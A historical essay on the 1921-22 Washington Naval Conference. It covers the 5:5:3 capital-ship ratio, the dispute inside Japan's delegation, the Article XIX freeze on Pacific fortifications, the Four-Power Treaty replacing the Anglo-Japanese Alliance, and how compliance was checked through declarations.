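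But both navies believed it, and reassurance depended on what they believed. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, said that the two navies' studies matched exactly, and that this was why the Americans insisted on 60 per cent and the Japanese on 70. An American fleet strong enough to rescue the Philippines was also strong enough to defeat Japan in its own waters. No single ratio could make both navies feel safe while the American fleet could cross the ocean and fight on arrival.

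### The two Katōs

The quarrel inside the Japanese delegation was fiercer than the one with Hughes. It set Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, against Katō Kanji, who was no relation. Both argued from the fact that the United States was far richer than Japan.

Kanji argued that Japan needed a higher ratio because the United States was wealthy. The Americans could keep a modest fleet in peacetime because their factories could turn to building warships once a war had begun. Japan lacked that capacity and would have to win an early battle with the ships it already had. He also argued that honour gave a sovereign country a right to equality, and said that accepting 70 per cent was already the most Japan could concede. He told Tokyo that the Americans, with British support, were dictating an unequal treaty.

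The minister thought that American wealth made any race hopeless. In February 1919 he told a committee of the Diet that Japan could not compete with the United States. He argued that a country's peacetime armament had to match its means, and that "avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means is the essence of national defence". He ignored a navy committee's resolution of July 1921 that Japan absolutely required 70 per cent. Hughes's speech dumbfounded him, according to Asada, but he decided at once that Japan had no choice but to accept.

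Kanji compared 60 per cent with the 70 per cent that his war plans required, while the minister compared it with what Japan would have without a treaty. The tonnages in Hughes's plan allow a rough estimate of the latter. If both countries had finished the ships they had begun and kept the older ones Hughes was willing to leave them, Japan would have had about 53 per cent of the American tonnage in 1925. Kanji's supporters could have answered that eight more Japanese ships were due by 1928. If these were as large as the others and the Americans built nothing further, the ratio would have risen to a little over 80 per cent. But the minister no longer believed that Japan could afford them.

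Hara Kei, the prime minister, had chosen the navy minister to lead the delegation because no civilian could have restrained the navy. Kanji ordered the telegraph officer to send his dissent straight to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo. But the navy minister had already used a private channel to his deputy there to get the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō. Tōgō had destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, and his opinion carried great weight with the navy. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji wept and shouted that "war with America starts now". The disagreement between the two men later split the navy.

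An American naval view of April 1922, reproduced by Teaching American History, was that the argument over 6 or 7 was "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective. That was unfair to Kanji, who plainly cared about little else, but partly true of the minister. He considered American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important than a few points of tonnage, and he accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifications there.

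### What American codebreakers read

Unknown to Katō, a small American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was decoding the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, concludes that this knowledge helped the American negotiators hold out until Japan agreed to that ratio.

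He doubts that it decided the outcome. The United States and Britain both wanted 5:5:3 and were in a strong position to insist on it, and the New York Times had guessed Japan's limit without access to the telegrams. Asada's account supports this view, since it says Katō decided to accept on the opening day. Reading the telegrams probably helped Hughes hold firm more than it changed Katō's mind. Hughes told Jusserand on 5 December that he was still waiting to hear Japan's attitude, and a negotiator in his place who didn't know Tokyo's instructions might have offered 65 per cent to save the conference. Even then, the American fleet would have been 1.54 times the size of Japan's, slightly more than the Japanese navy calculated an attacker needed.

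The British codebreakers were better than Yardley's and read the main American and Japanese codes, but they depended on telegrams that passed over cables Britain could tap. Tokyo sent its key instructions directly to Washington, and Hughes had no need to cable his plans abroad. Yardley learned almost nothing about British policy. Balfour had to work out his government's reply to Hughes's plan while he sat waiting to speak.

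### The ratio in the treaty and the ratio at sea

The treaty set ceilings that match 5:5:3 exactly. The ships it let each navy keep do not.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 5 : 5 : 3 |
| Ships kept at the start | 500,650 tons | 580,450 tons | 301,320 tons | 5 : 5.8 : 3.0 |
| After the permitted completions | 525,850 tons | 558,950 tons | 301,320 tons | 5 : 5.3 : 2.9 |

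The ceilings applied to "replacement tonnage", the new ships that would gradually replace the old. They equalled fifteen 35,000-ton ships each for the United States and Britain, and nine for Japan. In the year-by-year schedule printed by His Majesty's Stationery Office, the last replacements were due in 1942, more than five years after the treaty lapsed. Until then, the ratio described the fleet each navy was allowed to work towards.

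Japan's actual tonnage started at 60.2 per cent of America's and fell to 57.3 per cent when the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia* were complete. The United States had gained these two ships in exchange for letting Japan keep the *Mutsu*, so keeping her lowered Japan's ratio by almost three points. By the American rule for a Pacific crossing, the American margin over Japan on arrival rose from 16 per cent to 22. Japan's tonnage rose from 52 to 54 per cent of Britain's.

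France and Italy had no part in this argument. Hughes told Jusserand that he had to settle the ratio among the other three first, because only they could go on racing. The treaty then gave France and Italy ceilings of 175,000 tons each, a third of the American figure. France kept about 217,700 tons of existing ships and Italy about 179,900 (in tons of 2,240 pounds), so both began above their ceilings. They could lay down new capital ships from 1927, during the naval holiday, and could fit larger guns to their old ones. When France ratified the treaty in August 1923, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests, and that nobody could extend them to other types of ship.

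### What Britain gave up by accepting parity

The prime ministers of the Empire had already conceded in July everything that Balfour conceded at Washington, including equality with the United States. Equality still looked like a great and reassuring concession, because a government that expected to fight the Americans would hardly have wanted a fleet only equal to theirs when its own was spread across a worldwide empire. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, had said that Britain's aim was to keep what it had and seize nothing more.

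He conceded less than that in ships. Britain began with 16 per cent more capital-ship tonnage than the United States and was still 6 per cent ahead after the new ships joined both fleets. According to Ferris, officers of the two navies privately agreed that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea.

How much Britain gave up by accepting parity depends on what Congress would have done without a treaty. If the Americans had finished all fifteen ships and Britain its four battlecruisers, Britain would have had about 69 per cent of the American tonnage in 1925, counting the older ships that Hughes's plan left to each. Britain would then have gained from equality, and even a British government with the worst intentions would have accepted it. Thomas Buckley, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, thinks that Hughes got a better ratio by not building than he would probably have got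 by building. If he is right, Britain gave up a lead it might well have kept, and its acceptance is better evidence that it did not regard the United States as an enemy. The American record after 1922 supports Buckley's view. The United States was spending about $350 million a year on its navy and could have afforded another $100 million, but three successive administrations chose not to spend it.

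## The freeze on Pacific fortifications

The 5:5:3 ratio did not account for the distance between fleets. To fight Japan, the American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific, and its strength on arrival would have depended on where it could refuel and make repairs. Article XIX of the Five-Power Treaty therefore froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, asked for the freeze in return for accepting 60 per cent.

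### What distance did to a fleet

In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, a confidential lecture to the Army War College, Captain Schofield (1923) said that ships without outlying bases were "almost helpless". To show how big a base had to be, he said that the American fleet and its supply ships would number at least 600 vessels and would spread over 1,200 square miles at sea in hostile waters. Pearl Harbor in Hawaii would have docks and workshops but no large sheltered anchorage, so he counted San Francisco as the nearest real base to the Philippines. Manila had a fine harbour, but the fleet could use it only if the garrison held it until the fleet came.

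In his April 1922 account of the American naval view, reproduced by Teaching American History, William Howard Gardiner put Hawaii 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila about 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Both Guam and the Philippines are less than 1,400 miles from Japan's main naval bases. Gardiner reckoned that a fleet based on Hawaii, however large, was powerless more than about 2,000 miles to the west. Time magazine later gave 2,500 miles as the usual limit for safe operation. By either figure, Guam was too far from Hawaii for a fleet to operate there unless fuel and stores were waiting.

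The American planners' rule of a 10 per cent loss for every 1,000 nautical miles gives a less absolute answer. They allowed for a 30 per cent loss, which fits a battle 3,000 miles out, a little short of Guam for a fleet sailing from Hawaii. The table extends the rule to a battle off Manila between ten American ships and six Japanese, and deducts 14 per cent from the Japanese fleet for its own voyage.

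| Main American base | Miles to Manila | American strength on arrival | Japanese strength on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, if developed | 1,500 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Hawaii | 4,800 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| San Francisco | 6,900 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The dispute over 60 or 70 per cent concerned one ship in ten, while by this rough estimate a base at Guam was worth three. Zimm notes that the rule never specified whether to subtract each loss from the fleet's original strength, as here, or from what remained. With the second method, a fleet from Hawaii has a strength of 6.0, and Guam is still worth two and a half ships.

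Schofield described another danger that the rule omits. An American fleet that arrived without a harbour would have to seize one, and Japan could defend the likely harbours with its large army, so the American advantage in battleships might be gone before the two fleets met.

### The conversations of 1 and 2 December

People in Washington were discussing a freeze by late November. A press report of 23 November, archived by Papers Past, described strong American support for leaving Guam and the Philippines as they were if Japan accepted the same for Yap and the Marshall and Caroline Islands, which it had taken from Germany.

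The bargaining took place in private. In September 1936 a State Department official named Dooman read parts of the unpublished minutes to a meeting in Washington, and Pell copied them down in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Katō first suggested the freeze to Balfour on 1 December 1921 and explained it to Balfour and Hughes together the next day. He still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but he did not want to argue the technical case again. He needed a way to justify 60 per cent, and the loss of the battleship *Mutsu*, to the Japanese public. If he could not, he said, resentment would spoil the good feeling that a real settlement needed.

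Katō had noticed that news of fortifications on the American islands always caused "alarm and apprehension" in Japan. He said it would help him if the United States agreed not to add to its defences or bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would not fortify Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores, or Oshima. He warned that even with this concession he would find it hard to accept 60 per cent.

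Hughes had already responded to the idea on 1 December with a different plan. He thought the American people would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested that the United States and Japan should each remain free to fortify after notifying the other. The country notified could then end the whole naval agreement. If the American public insisted on fortifying Guam, for example, Japan would be free to build ships. Hughes described this as a personal idea that he had not yet put to Harding or his fellow delegates.

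On 2 December he moved towards Katō's plan but attached conditions. Japan would have to accept the American naval proposal and the Four-Power Treaty as parts of one settlement, and all four parties to that treaty would have to accept limits on fortifications. He did not get the last of these. France, the fourth party, had Pacific islands, but Article XIX placed no obligation on it.

The Japanese government also wanted a single settlement. A few days later, Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Uchida was ready to yield on the ratio as part of a wider agreement that included fortifications. The cabinet had taken the question away from its naval experts and left it to the delegation. Uchida told the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers, that Japan must not be isolated, and its members did not discuss the choice between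 60 and 70 per cent. The details of the freeze took longer to settle, and Japan's general approval reached Washington only at the end of January, according to Papers Past's *Arms Conference*.

### Why a freeze reassured Japan more than a promise of notice

Under Hughes's first plan, Japan would have had warning of an American base and could legally have responded by building battleships, but this would have been a poor response. A battleship ordered in 1921 would have joined the fleet in about three and a half years. If a defended harbour at Guam took two years to build (an invented figure), the American fleet could have used it for eighteen months before Japan's first new ship was ready. Katō also believed that Japan could not afford the ships, and he had come to Washington to escape the race that the plan would have allowed Japan to re-enter.

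Signing the freeze was also stronger evidence that the United States did not plan to attack Japan than signing the notice plan would have been, provided that it would otherwise have built the base. A government planning an attack could have signed the notice plan without giving up anything, since it could give notice once it was ready. Under the freeze, it would have had to go without the base it needed or openly break a treaty.

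The notice plan did have an advantage for the United States. If Japan had begun to threaten the Philippines, the United States could have lawfully fortified them and left Japan to decide whether the naval treaty was still worth keeping. Under the freeze, the United States would have had to accept the danger or denounce the treaty, and even after denouncing it, could not have started work before 1937.

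Hughes had also tried to separate naval bases, which he thought others might see as offensive, from defensive fortifications. Gardiner's account of Guam shows why this would not have reassured Japan. He wrote that the island needed only naval stores and enough defences to keep off a battle fleet. An American fleet could then refuel there and cut Japan's sea routes to the Philippines and to its own islands further south. The guns defending Guam would therefore also have protected the fuel for an attack. The treaty dropped the distinction and froze both bases and fortifications.

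### What Article XIX froze

The article froze fortifications and naval bases in the listed territories as they stood on 6 February 1922, the day of signing. Its text, printed with the other conference papers of Harding and Hughes, barred the powers from building new ones, enlarging ship repair and maintenance facilities there, or strengthening the coast defences. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was usual in peacetime.

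| | Frozen | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians | Hawaii, and islands close to the mainland United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong, and its Pacific islands east of 110° east | Singapore, Australia and its territories, New Zealand, and islands close to Canada |
| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoos (Ryukyus), Formosa and the Pescadores | The main home islands |

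Each power's list also covered any Pacific islands it might acquire later, apart from those within the American and British exemptions. The freeze did not cover Singapore, which lies at about 104° east, outside the British zone, or Japan's home islands, which were not on the Japanese list. That list also left out the former German islands, where a League of Nations mandate already barred fortifications, although Americans later suspected Japan of fortifying the islands anyway.

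The freeze applied to works on shore but not to mobile forces, and both navies were looking for ways to do without the bases they had given up. Schofield found nothing in the treaty to stop the United States from keeping any number of submarines and aircraft in the Philippines. He also wanted a garrison strong enough to hold Manila Bay for two months, guns and ammunition stored in advance on Corregidor, the island at its entrance, and an army force at home ready to sail on 48 hours' notice. He noted that since the conference Japan had changed its plans in favour of larger cruisers and longer-range submarines.

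### What each power gave up

The United States gave up the most. It could not develop any base west of Hawaii until the treaty ended. Katō had wanted the freeze to cover Hawaii too, but the treaty exempted it, and a fleet based there could protect the American west coast.

Katō had offered three places, and Japan's list grew to six. Japan gave up some military advantage with the additions, because the Bonins and the Kuriles lay on the approaches to its home islands and a fortified Formosa would have been a useful base for attacking the Philippines. But Japan needed a forward base much less than the United States did, since its home dockyards were already within reach of Manila and Guam and it could improve them as it pleased.

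Britain gave up the right to strengthen Hong Kong but kept the right to build at Singapore. Schofield admired how the British managed this. The Admiralty had decided to develop Singapore in June 1921, and although the port fell well within the principle of Article XIX, nobody at the conference proposed including it. The minister in charge of the navy later told Parliament that the base was no more aimed at any great power than Malta or Gibraltar was. Britain could therefore build the kind of base that the freeze denied to the United States, though Singapore was better suited to protecting Australia and the Indian Ocean than to attacking Japan.

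The freeze made it harder for an American fleet to cross the Pacific, which eased a problem for Japan that no battleship ratio could solve. The harder crossing gave Japanese officers good reason to feel safer, but it also left the Philippines less safe.

### American objections, and the reply that Congress would not have paid

Several retired American officers protested in public. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute quotes their warning of "the eclipse of American sea power" and their complaint that Article XIX crippled the navy's ability to protect the Philippines. In 1927, *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, argued that the public had noticed the limits on ships but had mostly missed the limits on where navies could use them, which worked against the United States.

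Gardiner made the fullest case. He expected that Japan could capture Guam and most of the Philippine islands in about the first two weeks of a war, and that the United States would then need about three years to win back a base in the region. In his view, the 5:3 ratio did not describe the balance in the Far East at all, because the United States had virtually disarmed there and Japan had not. He also thought that the United States, by ruling the Philippines, had taken on a moral duty to defend them. On this view, Hughes had made Japan feel secure partly by leaving the Filipinos, who had no delegation at the conference, less safe.

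Schofield complained that his country had given up new ships and the right to build bases, "but no one gave us anything". That was unfair, since Japan had accepted a smaller fleet than its navy wanted and had frozen fortifications on islands of its own. But he was right that distance mattered. If the American fleet could not reach the western Pacific ready to fight, its lead in tonnage was worth much less there.

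Defenders of the treaty replied that the bases would never have been built anyway. Maurer, writing in The National Interest, says that Hughes accepted the exchange because he believed, correctly, that Congress would not pay for major bases at Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime. The record before and after the treaty supports him. The United States took both from Spain in 1898 but had built no major fleet base in either by 1922. Early in 1939, when the treaty no longer applied, members of Congress argued over Guam for three days, as Time reported, and the House of Representatives refused to fund its harbour.

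As with the scrapped battleships, the reply weakens the freeze as evidence of American goodwill, but the freeze still limited what the United States could do. A war scare might have quickly persuaded Congress to pay for the navy's base, but the freeze would have barred the navy from building it. The officers' complaint therefore had some force even if Congress was as unwilling to spend as Hughes supposed.

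Gardiner's word "powerless" was too strong, however. Schofield wanted to rush the fleet and an army to Manila before the garrison fell. Other officers preferred to advance in stages, taking islands for bases on the way, and according to Zimm this became the navy's strategy in 1934. In 1925 the head of the navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft to make up for the missing bases. An American fleet could still reach Japan, but it would have to capture harbours first, and the war would take longer. The freeze therefore gave Japan time to prepare or negotiate, even if Japan had attacked first.

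### Why the United States refused to renew the freeze in 1936

The treaty was due to lapse at the end of 1936. That September, Britain proposed that the three powers keep Article XIX as a separate agreement, with a new right to modernise and extend existing fortifications. Officials from the State, War and Navy Departments met to decide on a reply, and Pell took notes.

No one present wanted to fortify the Philippines. General Stanley Embick said the army considered them indefensible and that they would be a military burden in a war with Japan. Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, thought it absurd to talk of fortifying them after failing to do so for 38 years. The simplest course might have been to renew the promise not to fortify them, since the United States would have given up nothing by doing so.

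Norman Davis, who had negotiated for the United States at the London naval conference the previous winter, raised that possibility himself, since Japan might take a refusal as a sign of hostility. But he argued that the freeze had been one link in a chain that Japan had broken in several places, most recently by walking out of the London conference. The United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, he said, and had got extreme instability instead. Dooman added that the freeze had been a concession to Japan in 1922 and that the United States should not grant it again without getting something back. Davis also feared that talks on fortifications would lead to a three-power non-aggression pact that left Japan free to deal with the Soviet Union.

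British motives also puzzled the meeting. In February Robert Craigie, a Foreign Office official, had told Davis that Britain wanted to renew the freeze to resist pressure at home to fortify Hong Kong. Fortifying it, he said, would provoke Japan and give it a pretext to fortify Formosa. By September the British wanted an amendment allowing them to fortify Hong Kong. Embick suspected that they were trying to draw the United States into a negotiation and leave it "holding the bag". Craigie's first argument was still a good one, because the freeze had so far held back the race in bases he described.

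The officials decided not to discuss renewal. The reply of 24 September, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, declined the proposal but added that the United States had "no present intention" of changing the state of fortifications in the Pacific. Japan now had a statement that a later president could drop without breaking any agreement, instead of a binding promise. Two weeks later Claude Swanson, the secretary of the navy, made even that statement sound conditional by saying that fortifications must be met with other fortifications, according to The Press' *Islands in the Pacific* (1936).

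*Bases in Pacific* (Papers Past) reported that the administration kept its refusal secret until after the November election. On 18 November Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that only the United States had answered (Hansard, 1936). When members pressed him again on 9 December about Japan's reply, he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1936). The freeze lapsed with the rest of the treaty three weeks later.

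## The Four-Power Treaty and the end of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance

The 5:5:3 ratio treated the three navies separately, but Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. An American planner who added their fleets together could read the ratio as 8 to 5 against the United States. The Four-Power Treaty replaced the alliance with a promise to consult that did not oblige the signatories to fight for one another.

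### Why Americans added the two fleets together

Britain and Japan formed their alliance on 30 January 1902, chiefly because both feared Russian expansion in Asia. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought a single enemy, and to join the war if a second enemy entered it. In 1905 they agreed instead to help each other if even one power attacked, and extended the alliance to cover India. *A Matter of Imperial Defence* (Sugawara, 2014) traces Arthur Balfour's part in the alliance from beginning to end. Balfour opposed it at first because he thought it useless for defending India, but he extended it as prime minister in 1905 and later led the British delegation that agreed to end it at the Washington conference.

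By 1921 the Russian empire had fallen and Germany had lost its Pacific colonies. The United States had the only strong navy left in the Pacific outside the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, so Americans concluded that the alliance was now aimed at them.

The alliance did not bind Britain to fight the United States. In 1911 Britain and Japan agreed that neither had to go to war with a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty, and Britain was then negotiating one with Washington. The Senate amended that treaty so heavily that President Taft abandoned it. Britain later told Japan that it would treat a weaker peace treaty, signed with the United States in 1914, as meeting the condition. American admirals therefore had to rely on Britain's interpretation of the 1911 agreement. Even if Britain stayed neutral, they might have had to keep ships in the Atlantic.

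On 30 May 1921 Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, warned the British cabinet that the Americans might build "against Great Britain and Japan combined". If they had, no ratio could have satisfied all three countries. The American fleet (*A*) would have had to match the British (*B*) and Japanese (*J*) fleets together, so that *A* ≥ *B* + *J*. But that July the British Empire's prime ministers adopted a standard that required a fleet at least equal to the American one, so that *B* ≥ *A*. Both conditions can hold only if Japan has no fleet. A naval agreement therefore depended on persuading the United States to count the British and Japanese fleets separately.

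### A treaty Britain could neither renew nor drop

Lloyd George told the cabinet on 30 June that Britain could not quarrel with the United States, must not insult Japan, and needed China's support. Renewing the alliance would offend the Americans and the Chinese, but dropping it would offend the Japanese.

British officials feared that ending the alliance could make Japan an enemy. In May 1918 Japan's prime minister, Terauchi Masatake, had indicated that Japan might ally with Germany after the war to escape isolation, and the Foreign Office was still citing the remark in 1920. The British ambassador in Tokyo expected Japan to be "decidedly hostile" if it was not an ally. Britain was also short of bases in the East. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy, concluded that while Singapore was still undeveloped, and without a reliable American promise to help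 defend the Pacific, Britain had "everything to lose and nothing to gain" strategically by ending the alliance.

The prime ministers of the Dominions, the Empire's self-governing countries, discussed whether to renew the alliance at the Imperial Conference, which opened in London on 20 June. Arthur Meighen of Canada strongly opposed renewal. Canada would suffer from any quarrel between Britain and the United States, and Meighen believed the Americans would dislike a two-power alliance however Britain reworded it. He could accept an agreement that included the United States.

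William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, wanted to renew the alliance. He doubted that the United States would commit itself permanently to the Pacific, and he would rather have Japan as an ally than as a threat. William Massey of New Zealand agreed. Balfour asked Lord Beatty, the professional head of the navy, whether the Americans could protect Australia in Britain's place. Beatty thought they could do so "far less easily than we can", because their bases were far away.

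The 1921 Imperial Conference left the Anglo-Japanese Alliance in force, though its members hoped to replace it with a larger agreement among Britain, Japan and the United States. According to the official summary in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Conference of Prime Ministers and Representatives of the United Kingdom, the Dominions* (1921), the alliance would continue until a year after either government gave notice. Some people thought that the two governments had given notice in July 1920, when they sent the League of Nations a notification about the alliance, but the Lord Chancellor, Britain's senior law officer, ruled that this did not count. Two other accounts get the outcome wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Four-Power Treaty* says that Britain allowed the alliance to expire in 1921, and WordDisk's *1921 Imperial Conference* says that it expired because the prime ministers could not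 agree to renew it.

The prime ministers disagreed about what to do if no such agreement emerged. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, proposed continuing the alliance in that case, with changes to suit the League's rules. India, Australia and New Zealand supported him, while Canada and South Africa objected that this would leave British diplomats too little room to manoeuvre. They did not have to settle the question, because the Washington talks succeeded.

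### How Balfour's draft became a four-power pact

Balfour drafted a treaty between Britain, the United States and Japan on the voyage to America. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, uses British records to trace what happened to the draft. Balfour gave it to Charles Evans Hughes on 11 November, the day before the conference opened. Under its terms, the three powers would respect one another's territory and consult if an outsider threatened it. Any two of them could also form a defensive alliance against such a threat, provided they told the third.

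Kijūrō Shidehara, Japan's ambassador in Washington, was ill in bed when the conference began, and the Japanese delegation had left political questions to him. Balfour therefore had to wait until 23 November to show the draft to Admiral Katō, and Balfour received Shidehara's version three days later. Shidehara had removed the clause on defensive alliances, which would have let Japan ally with Britain again, to make the agreement easier for the Americans to accept. He had also added a joint conference for disputes among the members.

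Historians disagree about how much Balfour wanted that provision. Sugawara thinks he meant to keep the option of reviving the alliance and gave it up when neither Japan nor the United States supported him. According to Capistrano, he included it only so that Japan would not feel abandoned, and expected to lose it. Balfour told Curzon that Shidehara's deletion was "very satisfactory", which supports Capistrano's view. But his list of aims for the draft included leaving Britain free to renew a defensive alliance if Germany or Russia threatened Japan again. He probably wanted the option, though not enough to risk losing the American signature.

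The Americans made two further changes. Hughes wanted the treaty to cover only islands, because the Senate would not accept one that seemed to endorse Japan's position in Shandong, the Chinese province where Japan had seized a German-leased port in 1914. He also wanted to include France. He told Balfour on 28 November that a minority in the Senate was hostile to Britain and would accept the treaty more easily if France joined. French membership also meant that Britain and Japan could not outnumber the United States at a joint conference. Hughes justified excluding the Netherlands, which had Pacific islands but was not a naval power, and Italy, which had a navy but no islands there.

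A Japanese diplomat had told the British that limiting the agreement to three powers mattered even more to him than its contents. Japan was giving up a special relationship with Britain for membership of a group, and each new member made that membership less special.

| | Balfour's draft, 11 November | Shidehara's draft, 26 November | Treaty, 13 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Three | Four, with France |
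| Area | Pacific islands and bordering territories | The Pacific and the Far East | Pacific islands only |
| Dispute between members | Consultation only if another power's action endangered their rights | Joint conference | Joint conference |
| Threat from outside | Consult; any two may form a defensive alliance | Consult on joint or separate measures | Consult on joint or separate measures |

### What the four powers promised

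The treaty had four short articles. In Article I, the members agreed to respect one another's rights in their "insular possessions and insular dominions" in the Pacific. If two of them had a dispute over those rights that ordinary diplomacy could not settle, they would invite the others to a joint conference. Under Article II, the members would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about how to respond to aggression by an outside power, according to the text on Papers Past. The treaty would run for ten years, and after that until a member gave a year's notice. Article IV, printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1922), ended the Anglo-Japanese Alliance once all four governments had ratified the treaty.

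The Four-Power Treaty did not oblige anyone to fight. In his report to his government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), New Zealand's delegate, Sir John Salmond, called it a treaty of consultation and co-operation, "not a treaty of armed alliance". If an outside power had seized Guam, Britain, Japan and France would have had to discuss it with the United States, but the treaty would not have required them to do anything more.

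A declaration signed with the treaty also excluded from the members' joint conferences any matters that international law left to each country alone. Japan could not, for example, use a conference to challenge American or Australian immigration laws, a serious grievance in Tokyo since at least the peace talks of 1919. The United States also reserved its position on the former German islands that Japan held under League mandate.

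The treaty's phrase "insular dominions" included Japan's home islands, but the Japanese government wanted the treaty to cover only its outlying possessions. On 6 February 1922 the four powers signed a supplement, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Treaty Series No. 670*, that limited the treaty's coverage of Japanese territory to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the mandated islands. The treaty still covered Australia and New Zealand.

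### The Senate's reservation

Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, presented the treaty to the conference as a way to prevent war by relying on the signatories' "good faith and honest intentions", as The Spectator (1921) reported. He then had to get it through a Senate that had refused to join the League of Nations. William Borah, Hiram Johnson of California and James Reed of Missouri led the opposition. They argued that it was an alliance in disguise, and that a country which had agreed to consult about "joint" measures would find it hard to stay out of them. Opponents also pressed Lodge to say who had written the treaty. The British cabinet had foreseen this problem and wanted the Americans to appear as the main authors of any treaty.

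To meet the first objection, the Senate attached a reservation by Frank Brandegee of Connecticut. It recorded the American understanding that the treaty contained "no commitment to armed force, no alliance, no obligation to join in any defense". On 24 March 1922 the Senate approved the treaty by 67 votes to 27, four more than the required two-thirds. Although the treaty had contained no military promise to begin with, the reservation removed any hope in Tokyo that consultation might in practice lead to American help.

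The alliance lasted another seventeen months. The Four-Power Treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, the same day as the naval treaty, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States*.

### Whom the exchange reassured

The United States gained most from the end of the alliance. Its planners no longer had to add Japan's ships to Britain's when they counted possible enemies, so equality with the Royal Navy now meant near equality in a war with Britain. Ending the alliance was also good evidence that Britain did not expect such a war. A government that did would hardly have given up the world's third-largest navy as a possible partner, especially while its naval base at Singapore was undeveloped. The Americans did not know how bluntly British strategists had described the disadvantages of losing Japan as an ally, but they could infer most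 of them from a map.

For Japan, however, the end of the alliance worsened the possible odds. Without Britain as an ally, a Japanese officer had to consider facing the British and American fleets together, at 10 to 3. The 70 per cent of American strength that the Japanese navy had wanted would have made little difference against both.

Japan lost less military help than this suggests, because Britain had already made clear that it would not fight the United States, and neither Russia nor Germany was in a position to attack. Its more serious loss was diplomatic. Frank Ashton-Gwatkin of the Foreign Office wrote before the conference that the alliance openly recognised Japan as the equal of the European powers and protected it from isolation, and that this gave Britain some influence over Japanese policy. He hoped that a three-power agreement would preserve both benefits. The Four-Power Treaty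 gave Japan a seat beside the other great powers, but none of them had a particular duty to support it.

Akira Iriye, in *After Imperialism* (1965), argued that the conference destroyed the old system by which the empires had kept a balance among themselves, and that the powers then failed to build enough on the new agreements. On this view, the end of the alliance made the region less stable. Ian Nish, the leading historian of the alliance, thought the alliance was "really dead before its termination", because Britain and Japan had lost their common enemy when Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

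Nish is persuasive about the military side, but the Japanese still valued the alliance. During the conference, Shidehara sent word to the British that Japan "desired nothing so much as" its renewal. However, the alliance was unlikely to restrain Japan for much longer. Japan was Britain's ally in 1915 when it presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, a list of claims to territory, railways and political influence, and in 1917 Britain secretly promised to support Japan's claims in Shandong in return for naval help. Replacing the alliance with the Four-Power Treaty therefore probably removed only a weak restraint on Japan, though it left Japan more isolated.

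The Four-Power Treaty did not apply to China, where Japan was most likely to expand, and the conference dealt with China separately. In the Nine-Power Treaty of 6 February 1922, the eight governments other than China promised to respect China's independence and territory, give one another's merchants equal opportunity, and seek no new special rights at the expense of friendly states. *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922* (Hattori, 2021) shows that Elihu Root, an American delegate, had drafted these principles to leave existing rights alone. In January Hughes tried to let an international board examine foreign concessions already in force, but Japan, Britain, France and Italy resisted and he gave way. The treaty had no means of enforcement. Japan made a more concrete concession in talks with China that British and American observers attended. It agreed to return the leased territory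 in Shandong, and China agreed to pay for the railway. This was useful evidence that Japan would give up some of its gains on the mainland, but Japan kept its rights in southern Manchuria, and in 1931 its army used them as a starting point for seizing the whole region.

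## How compliance was known without inspectors

The Five-Power Treaty gave no government the right to send officers into a foreign dockyard and set up no body to investigate complaints. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar arms agreements, found no sign that the naval negotiators had considered a control agency. Each navy watched the others through its own sources, which were good enough for battleships because they were very hard to hide.

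### What the treaty made each navy declare

The treaty named the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep at the start, ten of them Japanese. An eleventh Japanese capital ship would be a breach unless Japan had announced it as a permitted replacement, and an observer could recognize the breach without measuring the ship or arguing about its purpose.

Replacements came with paperwork. In the text printed by His Majesty's Stationery Office, each power had to tell the others promptly:

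- which old ship it was replacing
- when its government had authorised the new one
- when it laid her keel
- her standard displacement, and her length, beam and draught (the depth of hull below the waterline)
- when it completed her, with the tonnage and dimensions stated again

Similar rules covered warships built for foreign customers, so a yard could not excuse an oversized hull by calling it an export order. A power at war could not seize a warship it was building for another country. In peacetime, the only preparation for war allowed on merchant ships was stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

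No inspectors checked these declarations. They were useful because an attaché could compare them with what he saw, and because a government that had failed to declare a new ship could hardly claim a misunderstanding later.

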